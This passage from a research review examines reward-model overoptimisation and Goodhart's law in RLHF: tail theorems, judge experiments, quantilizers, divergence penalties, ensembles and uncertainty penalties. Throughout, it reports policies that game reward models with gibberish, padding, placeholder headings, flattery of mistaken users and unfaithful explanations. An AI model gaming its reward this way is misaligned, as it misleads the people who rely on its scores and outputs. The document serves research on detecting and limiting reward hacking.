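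To reduce the problem, Yang and colleagues randomly left out some criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion was sure to be rewarded. The table compares ordinary training with runs that dropped about half the criteria. The "late" figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark and policy size | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late gold score with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
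| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

The gold score declined in every case, though dropout usually made the decline smaller. With dropout, the largest policy lost 16 points from its peak on the scientific benchmark, compared with 22 under ordinary training. Dropping groups of criteria with similar meanings helped somewhat more. Dropping 60% of the criteria at random made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

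Some of the medical decline may be regressional Goodhart in the measurement. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy test results, so it probably overstates how good the policy was at that point. This could explain part of a three-point fall, but it could hardly explain a fall of 17 to 22 points. Yang and colleagues trained most configurations only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

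The stronger judge can also be wrong. Being harsher than GPT-4o mini by a fixed amount would not explain why its score fell while GPT-4o mini's rose, but errors that depend on the style of the answer could produce a false decline, as the researchers acknowledge. The answers suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer reached the length limit. At step 600, GPT-4o mini accepted the largest policy's answers on 89.5% of the scientific criteria, and the stronger judge accepted them on 46%. GPT-4o mini accepted an answer that the stronger judge rejected on 43% of the criteria, while the reverse happened on 0.1%.

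The paper calls its benchmarks "out-of-distribution" because their questions and rubrics were new to the policy. The answers could still resemble text that the judge, GPT-4o mini, had encountered in its own training. GPT-4o mini also isn't a reward model trained on preference pairs, so the study is evidence of overoptimisation against a fixed judge and only indirect evidence of extremal Goodhart.

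### Readable exploits and true nonsense

Most of the outputs in these experiments are bad in ways a reader can understand. They include wrong answers to a riddle, clumsy summaries, impressive-looking mathematics, and headings with little beneath them. Wang and colleagues list similar problems in other models, which pad their answers with repetition, agree with users who are mistaken, and write explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer. Some reasoning models also learn pointless loops of self-correction that look like careful thought.

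The optimised gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers is different because no reader would mistake it for an answer. It also came from an unusual procedure. In the experiments for Adv-RM, an earlier attack on reward models, plain overoptimisation seldom produced successful attacks.

A KL penalty is smaller for readable exploits than for gibberish, but that is probably not the main reason for this difference. Suppose the base policy pads one answer in 100 and writes a certain kind of gibberish once in a trillion responses. Always padding then gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and always writing the gibberish gives 27.6 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.5 and 2.8 points. Some optimised gibberish scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers, so if a policy found it, the higher score would easily outweigh the penalty.

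Finding the gibberish is much harder, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy has written. A million responses from the base policy would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including that gibberish even once, but they would include about 10,000 padded answers, which training would start to reinforce straight away. The experiment that produced the gibberish avoided this obstacle by scrambling every response before scoring it, so it searched among nonsense from the first step.

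The obstacle gets smaller as the policy changes, because text that the base policy almost never writes can become likely after many small steps. The repeated headings and placeholder lists in the rubric experiment show a partial shift of this kind. A much longer run could conceivably shift the policy further, though most developers would notice the decline in quality and stop before then.

Readable exploits can still be extremal Goodhart, as in the answer-length example. Flattery is more likely to be a learned shortcut, since raters may have preferred it in the training comparisons. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the reward model already overrated the habit in familiar responses, which the falling curves in these experiments don't show.

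## When does harder optimisation end up useless or harmful?

The effect of harder optimisation depends on how quickly large errors in the proxy reward become rare, and on whether the errors are related to quality. If the errors are independent of quality and large ones become rare fast enough, harder optimisation keeps improving the true reward. If large errors become rare slowly, optimisation mostly selects outputs with large errors, and the true reward ends up no better than where it started. It can fall below its starting point only if the errors depend on quality, for example because the proxy leaves out something people care about.

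### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that this probability multiplied by e^(at) goes to infinity as t grows, for every a > 0. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Log-normal distributions and power laws, such as P(error > t) = 1/t², are heavy-tailed.

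Among values of a standard normal that exceed 4, fewer than 1% also exceed 5. Under the power law, 64% do.

The tails of two independent quantities' distributions affect how the quantities add up to a large total. When true reward and error are both standard normal, each makes up half of the total on average, as in the earlier example. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with distributions whose density falls like e^(−√|x|), where one of the two makes up almost the whole total. If the error has the heavier tail, the error is nearly always the one that does so.

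### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL divergence

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can't do this if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. They produce outputs with extremely high scores somewhat more often than the base policy does, and otherwise behave almost identically.

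Suppose that P(error > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. Under the base policy, one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. If a new policy produces such errors once in 1,000 outputs, the KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / 0.99999999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

Since every one of these errors exceeds 10,000, the average error rises by at least about 10. It actually rises by about 20, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000 under this power law. Going further out makes the same gain cheaper:

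| Errors made more common | New frequency | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 20 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 |
| Above 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.000002 | 20 |
| Above 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00024 | 2,000 |

Raising the mean of a standard normal by m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats from the original distribution, so a rise of 10 requires at least 50 nats and a rise of 20 at least 200.

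The same formula limits how much true reward can change. If true reward is standard normal, a divergence of d nats can't raise or lower its average by more than √(2d). At 0.000002 nats, the limit is 0.002 standard deviations, so the policy's outputs are almost exactly as good as before, even though its proxy reward has risen by 20.

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which grew into the paper, objected that returning to the starting point is not very bad. A co-author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely, and that a developer whose alignment training achieves nothing still has an unaligned base model.

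The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to find something similar if the developer caps the KL divergence. Once a policy produces some outputs with large errors, it can raise its score without increasing the KL divergence by producing those outputs slightly less often but with larger errors, or by letting quality fall.

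They tested this by training a language model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. An ordinary reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Although training adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target, the policy learned to fill its responses with "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers had deliberately built this error into the proxy, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

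The loophole depends on how KL divergence treats rare events. Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the average probability ratio under the new policy, gives more weight to large ratios. It is about 4.6 nats for each of the first three rows in the table, so moving further out no longer reduces the divergence needed for the gain. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a range of heavy-tailed distributions that excludes power laws.

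### What each theorem assumes

Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems. In the last two, they model optimisation more simply than with a KL penalty, by keeping only outputs that score above a threshold t and letting t rise without limit.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean | Some change of distribution raises the mean without limit at vanishing KL divergence |
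| 2 | The quantity is light-tailed | Its mean can't move far at small KL divergence |
| 3 | As in 1, for a language model whose reward depends only on the finished text | Some policy achieves what theorem 1 describes |
| 4 | True reward and error are independent and light-tailed, true reward has no upper limit, and scores are continuous | True reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero |
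| 5 | True reward and error are independent, the error is subexponential (slightly stricter than heavy-tailed), and true reward has a finite mean and a much thinner tail | Average true reward returns to the base policy's average as t rises |
| 6 | True reward and error are independent, the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, and true reward has a finite mean and no upper limit | Average true reward grows without limit as t rises |

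The fourth result holds because the ideal penalised policy weights each response by e^(score/β). Since the score is true reward plus error, this weight equals e^(true reward/β) · e^(error/β). If true reward and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. So if true reward is standard normal under the base policy, its average under the ideal policy is 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1, however noisy the score is. More noise only makes the ideal policy diverge further from the base policy. The ideal policy exists for every β only if the tails are thinner than exponential, so the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one stated.

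In the threshold model, suppose an output must score above 10. An output with a true reward of 0 needs an error above 10, while one with a true reward of 2 needs an error above 8. With standard normal errors, the better output is about 80 million times as likely to pass. With heavy-tailed errors that follow the 1/t² power law, it is only 1.6 times as likely, and this advantage gradually disappears as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100, the ratio is 1.04.

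Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. True reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, true reward rose steadily. In five of the six simulations with log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose until n reached roughly 100 to 1,000, then began to decline. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger n. With the infinite-variance error, optimisation never produced a significant improvement.

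### Starling, Pythia and the best string a search could find

Nobody can observe a reward model's errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of its scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, unless heavy-tailed errors and heavy-tailed true rewards happen to cancel out. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B.

On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores had a somewhat heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense. On 16,000 short responses from Llama 2 7B-chat, a much more realistic base policy than random tokens, Starling's scores also looked approximately normal.

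Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also used a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24. Its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, or −10 per token, which is close to that of random text. Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats.

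The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.7, but its total is correct. For the gain in average reward, the printed formula subtracts a base average of 0.3329, which gives 0.019, but the printed result is 0.026, which fits a base average of −0.3329. Either way, the policy gains almost nothing. For the same 13.35 nats, it could have produced only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would average nearly five standard deviations above the mean if the scores are normally distributed.

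Starling therefore shows no sign of the heavy-tailed loophole. But light-tailed scores under the base policy don't rule out very high scores on outputs it rarely produces, because the tail only describes how often the base policy produces each score. A sample of 16,000 responses contains almost no information about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000, so it can miss outputs like the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers.

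Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only part of the space and that a stronger search might find higher scores. A KL penalty would discourage any single string this improbable. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always writing this string would be 134 points. But if many similar strings scored equally well, a policy could spread its output over all of them, and the penalty would depend on their total probability.

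### Useless, harmful and benign

Optimisation can be useless without being harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options goes to zero, and strong if it becomes negative. They prove which of these happens for several combinations of goal and error.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The table compares two kinds of independent error, one exponential with a mean of 0.1 and the other following the power law P(error > t) = (0.1/t)³ for t above 0.1. Adding either error to the goal gives a proxy that has a correlation of about 0.95 with the goal.

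| Options kept | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 90,000 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

With exponential errors, stricter selection eventually has no effect on the average goal value. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor. With power-law errors, stricter selection undoes nearly all the improvement. With normal errors, the average goal value would keep rising towards 1.

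El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of all options for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. The rule gives the right order of magnitude at best. In the table's power-law example, the threshold is the top 30%, but the average goal peaks when only the top 8% remain.

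If the goal follows a power law too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes more reliable under selection. For log-normal errors, numerical calculations suggested that the goal might rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. The second rise can't last, because by theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues the goal's average tends to 0.5, its value without selection.

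Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes by the goal's average as well as by the correlation:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative among the top options |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero |
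| Weak | It stays below its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The two papers define "strong" differently. The power-law example is strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but only weak by the 2025 definition, because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum. Two independent normals, the standard example of regressional Goodhart, are benign.

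### Errors that depend on quality

True reward should keep rising under harder optimisation, according to the tail theorems, if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Scores from Starling, an open reward model, looked light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall when they optimised against OpenAI's reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on true reward, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's models had heavier tails than the open ones.

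They show that even mild dependence can cancel the benefit of light tails. Suppose true reward is standard normal. For responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and for all others it is zero. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and it is perfect for the best responses. But the best responses never get a lucky error, so nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors. True reward can then never average more than 1 in the limit, whereas it would grow without bound if every response had the same noise. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours the better responses within the noisy band.)

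Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence too. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then among options that score above a high threshold m the goal averages about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 if the covariance is zero, 0.62 if it is 0.3 and 0.78 if it is −0.3. Whenever the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the outcome is benign. The fraction can be negative only if the error varies more, and then the covariance between proxy and goal, a + c, is also negative, so the proxy was misleading from the start. Jointly normal variables have the same straight-line relation everywhere, so they can't produce extremal Goodhart.

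The result is much worse in the second example, where the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors are more common when the goal is low. The errors overall follow a power law, for example P(error > t) = 1/t². About one option in 400 then scores above 20, and the goal averages only about 0.0025 among these options. With the thinner tail 1/t³, the average above the same threshold is even lower, at about 0.001. So when errors depend on the goal, a thinner tail doesn't necessarily make optimisation safer.

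El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. Stricter selection then drives the goal's average value towards minus infinity.

None of these theorems involves training data or unfamiliar text. The results for independent errors concern only the size of the errors, and in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors said that they had set out to model regressional Goodhart, although they considered extremal Goodhart more important overall. Extrapolation can matter when the errors are not independent. If a reward model is accurate on ordinary answers but sometimes wildly overrates gibberish, its largest errors fall on the worst outputs, much as in the last two examples. The theorems describe the consequences of such a pattern, but experiments are needed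 to find out whether a particular reward model has it.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

True reward can also fall when the proxy has no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that measures some of the things people value and ignores the rest, when resources are limited. Its example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

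Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can go below zero. The table follows an optimiser that raises the proxy as far as the resources allow:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
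| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first steps help because the neglected features started with more than their share. Later steps remove more value than they add, and the platform ends up worse than it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its minimum. They also give the conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The first condition typically holds because every feature has diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to increase.

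A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called this result unsurprising, because the model assumes that every improvement uses up resources. This criticism is partly fair. The optimiser can improve one feature without harming another until it reaches the resource limit, but hard optimisation takes it to that limit.

The paper examines two remedies. The first forbids the optimiser to change the omitted features, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to implement without a complete list of those features. The second regularly updates the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. At the start of the example, a unit of resources does seven times as much good when spent on revenue as on diversity, so a proxy built on revenue and engagement is sensible. When all four features reach 5, the designers should stop or choose a different proxy. If the steps are small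 enough and the optimiser never wastes resources, updating guarantees improvement.

A reward model that rewarded warmth and formatting but ignored accuracy could fail in this way if accuracy competed with them, for example because the response had a length limit. This fits the definition of extremal Goodhart, because the proxy and the goal rise together at first and then move in opposite directions. But it doesn't involve extrapolation, since the proxy measures warmth and formatting correctly throughout.

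*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure in which the proxy gives some reward for an intermediate step. In its example, an agent can stay in an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1, or move on to a goal with a very large reward. After reaching the goal, it must spend a long time in a state with zero reward. If the proxy gives the intermediate state just a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent maximises its average proxy reward by staying there forever.

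### When a policy runs into a boundary

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They consider environments with a finite number of states and actions, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

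In a two-dimensional version, a policy is a point (x, y), the proxy is x + y and the true reward is y, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. Suppose that x + 2y can't exceed 6 and y can't go below −1. Starting from (0, 0), the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally, which also raises the true reward. At (2, 2) the policy hits the boundary. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the boundary, but y falls by one unit for every two units that x rises. It ends at (8, −1), where the proxy is at its maximum of 7 and the true reward has fallen from 2 to −1.

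The proxy is as accurate at (8, −1) as at the start, and the true reward falls only because the policy can no longer increase both the proxy and the true reward. As with omitted features, extrapolation does not cause the drop.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments. They mixed pairs of random reward functions in different proportions to produce proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The fall was less likely when the angle was small.

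They also derive a rule for stopping early. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the developer should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the two-dimensional example, this threshold is 1. The gain is 1.41 on the way to the boundary and 0.45 along it, so the developer stops at (2, 2), where the true reward peaks.

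The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also gave up some reward, because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have kept rising. If the true reward in the example had been x, which is also at 45 degrees to the proxy, stopping at (2, 2) would have given a reward of 2 when 8 was available. On average, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. A developer also has to know an upper limit on the angle, which may require expensive measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements. If the assumed limit is too small, the true reward can fall as much as it would have without the rule.

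## What detects or limits the failure, and how well?

Developers can limit how hard they search for high scores, penalise unfamiliar outputs, retrain the reward model on outputs that fool it, or change what they reward. Limiting the search has mathematical guarantees, but it also holds back real improvement. Penalising unfamiliar outputs slows overoptimisation without ending it. Retraining the reward model also helps, though the main test used the same attack to generate the retraining data and to evaluate the result. Rewarding answers that pass a program's check removes the extrapolation problem, but only for tasks that a program can check.

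### Choosing at random from the best responses

Best-of-n picks the response most likely to have an inflated score. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a milder rule called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's possible outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy produces each one. To approximate q = 0.01, a developer could draw 10,000 responses and pick one of the best 100 at random.

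Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and all others become impossible. No output's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base policy) / q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a quantilizer with q = 0.01, whose expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. If the base policy causes some harm once in a million responses, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful or why the reward model overrates them.

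Best-of-100 also makes no response more than 100 times likelier than it is under the base policy, but its average score is lower than the quantilizer's. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer. Taylor showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

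A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this guarantee in terms of true reward. If the score overestimates true reward by k on average under the base policy, and never underestimates it, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average score minus k/q. The table assumes standard normal scores and k = 0.01.

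| q | Average score | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −6.63 |

In the worst case for the last row, the reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of responses and overrates each of the top 0.1% by 10 points. A reward model that overrates only rare gibberish comes fairly close to this worst case.

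Real reward models also underrate some responses, which weakens the guarantee. Carey shows that if the score can be too low by up to c points, the guaranteed reward falls by a further (1/q − 1)·c. With q = 0.03 and c = 0.1, this subtracts 3.2 points, more than the whole gain. This happens because small underestimates on ordinary responses can cancel large overestimates on rare ones, making the average error look small. If there is no limit on underestimates, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee. The k/q bound holds again if k is the average absolute error, because the quantilizer can multiply that by at most 1/q.

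Carey also tested quantilizers on three small tasks where the reward differed from the goal. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the goal was to travel forward without falling. An agent trained to maximise the reward leaned and fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than full optimisation on all three tasks. But only the hopping robot's quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat an agent that imitated every demonstration. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

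According to MIRI's post, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a developer applied q = 0.1 separately to each word of a 20-word answer, a harmful answer could become up to 10²⁰ times more likely. Applying q once to the whole answer avoids this, but an agent that makes a long series of decisions faces the same problem. The guarantee also depends on the base policy. If the base policy often causes some harm, a quantilizer may cause it even more often.

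*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the last point with a handful of possible outputs and two proxies. The base policy has an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy's main error is on a rare output, best-of-n raises true reward to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. A more restricted method, which can shift the policy only a limited amount along one feature, ends with a true reward of 0.60. The other proxy overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base policy, and best-of-n then lowers true reward from the start. The restricted method does no better with this proxy, as its true reward falls to 0.04 while its proxy reward reaches 0.87.

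### Replacing the KL penalty

A KL penalty charges for the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, so even a trillionfold increase costs only 27.6 nats. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), minus 1.

The chi-squared penalty doesn't take the logarithm of the probability ratio, so large ratios count in full. As a result, the ideal policy raises a response's probability only linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. In the earlier example with a KL penalty and β = 0.1, a lead of 2.8 points was enough for gibberish with a one-in-a-trillion probability to make up half of the ideal policy's output. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the same lead makes the gibberish 15 times likelier, or 15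 in a trillion. It would need a lead of about 100 billion points to make up half the output, though the strengths of the two penalties aren't strictly comparable.

The penalty restrains good responses just as much. If the base policy writes an excellent answer once in a thousand responses, and that answer scores 2.8 points higher than the others, the ideal policy writes it only about 1.5% of the time.

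Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy with this kind of penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, provided that the two rewards are correlated under the base policy. To see why, measure both in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Moving away from the base policy can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), so

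gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ.

If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward and its scores are normally distributed, sampling from the top 20% of responses guarantees a gain of 0.59 standard deviations in true reward, but sampling from the top 3% guarantees no gain. Reinforcement learning usually optimises much further than this. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, and the proxy score would have to rise by about 65 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The guarantee is therefore useful only for mild optimisation, although the penalty may still help beyond that.

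For agents, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A driver who steadily pulls the wheel slightly to one side takes nearly normal actions but soon ends up off the road, a difference that appears only in the occupancy measure. If a whole chat response counts as one action, the occupancy measure is the distribution of prompts and responses, so this change makes no difference.

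In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalties on actions. Chi-squared penalties also tended to be less sensitive than KL penalties to the chosen strength. Estimating the divergence between occupancy measures requires an extra network, trained to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's.

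The evidence is less favourable for best-of-n. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) report that a chi-squared rule developed by Huang and others stopped accuracy from falling as n grew, but for most combinations of policy and reward model it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The rule is therefore useful mainly when a developer doesn't know which n to choose.

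### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained with different random seeds disagree more about unusual responses, so disagreement can serve as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced three ways to combine the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) into one reward: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

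Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three rules:

combined score = −β · log(average over the models of e^(−score/β)).

A large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response a score of 5 and the other two give it −1:

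| β | Combined score | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −28.2 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault but still recommend the rule as a default, because a small ensemble reveals little about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

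The larger problem is that the models share errors. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model then has a typical error of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.10, but adding more models can't reduce it below 1. Disagreement reveals only the individual part, so if every model overrates some gibberish by 20 points, their scores will agree and the error will go undetected.

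The retraining experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble make less similar errors when each is pretrained separately, but separate pretraining runs are expensive. Models trained on the same comparisons can also all learn the same preference for long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

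Disagreement between reward models may also be a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same gold-labelled data with different seeds. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. The correlation was −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to fool one model. That policy had searched for responses that the other model scored low, so the stronger correlation mainly shows that the other model was right about them.

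In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the reward when disagreement is high either between models or between human judges. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial judges, not in language models. Singha explicitly assumes that the reward's error is larger where uncertainty is higher, which is false for errors that all the models and judges share.

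### Measuring how unfamiliar a response is

A developer can also measure unfamiliarity with a single reward model. Let h be the list of numbers that the network computes for a response, v the average list for ordinary responses, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how those numbers usually vary together. The penalised score is then

r(x, y) − η · √((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v)),

where η sets the strength. The square root measures distance from the average in units of the usual variation. If ordinary responses vary in politeness by 1 unit and in their use of odd symbols by 0.1 units, then 3 extra units of politeness add a distance of 3, but 3 extra units of odd symbols add 30. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind from the principle that a policy should avoid directions in which the reward model is uncertain.

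This penalty would also catch the strange text in the politeness example, which went five times as far along the politeness direction as any ordinary response. It can't catch a bad response whose numbers in the network are within the ordinary range.

Yu and colleagues detect unfamiliar responses by training a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal numbers. The predictor trains only on typical responses from the base policy, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. The developer subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score, then applies best-of-n as usual.

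The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, with answer correctness as the true reward. The predictor was trained only on questions from the training set of GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in brackets.

| Question set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
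|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On one question, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long solution that halved the wrong number and did not follow the required answer format. With the penalty, that solution ranked 996th.

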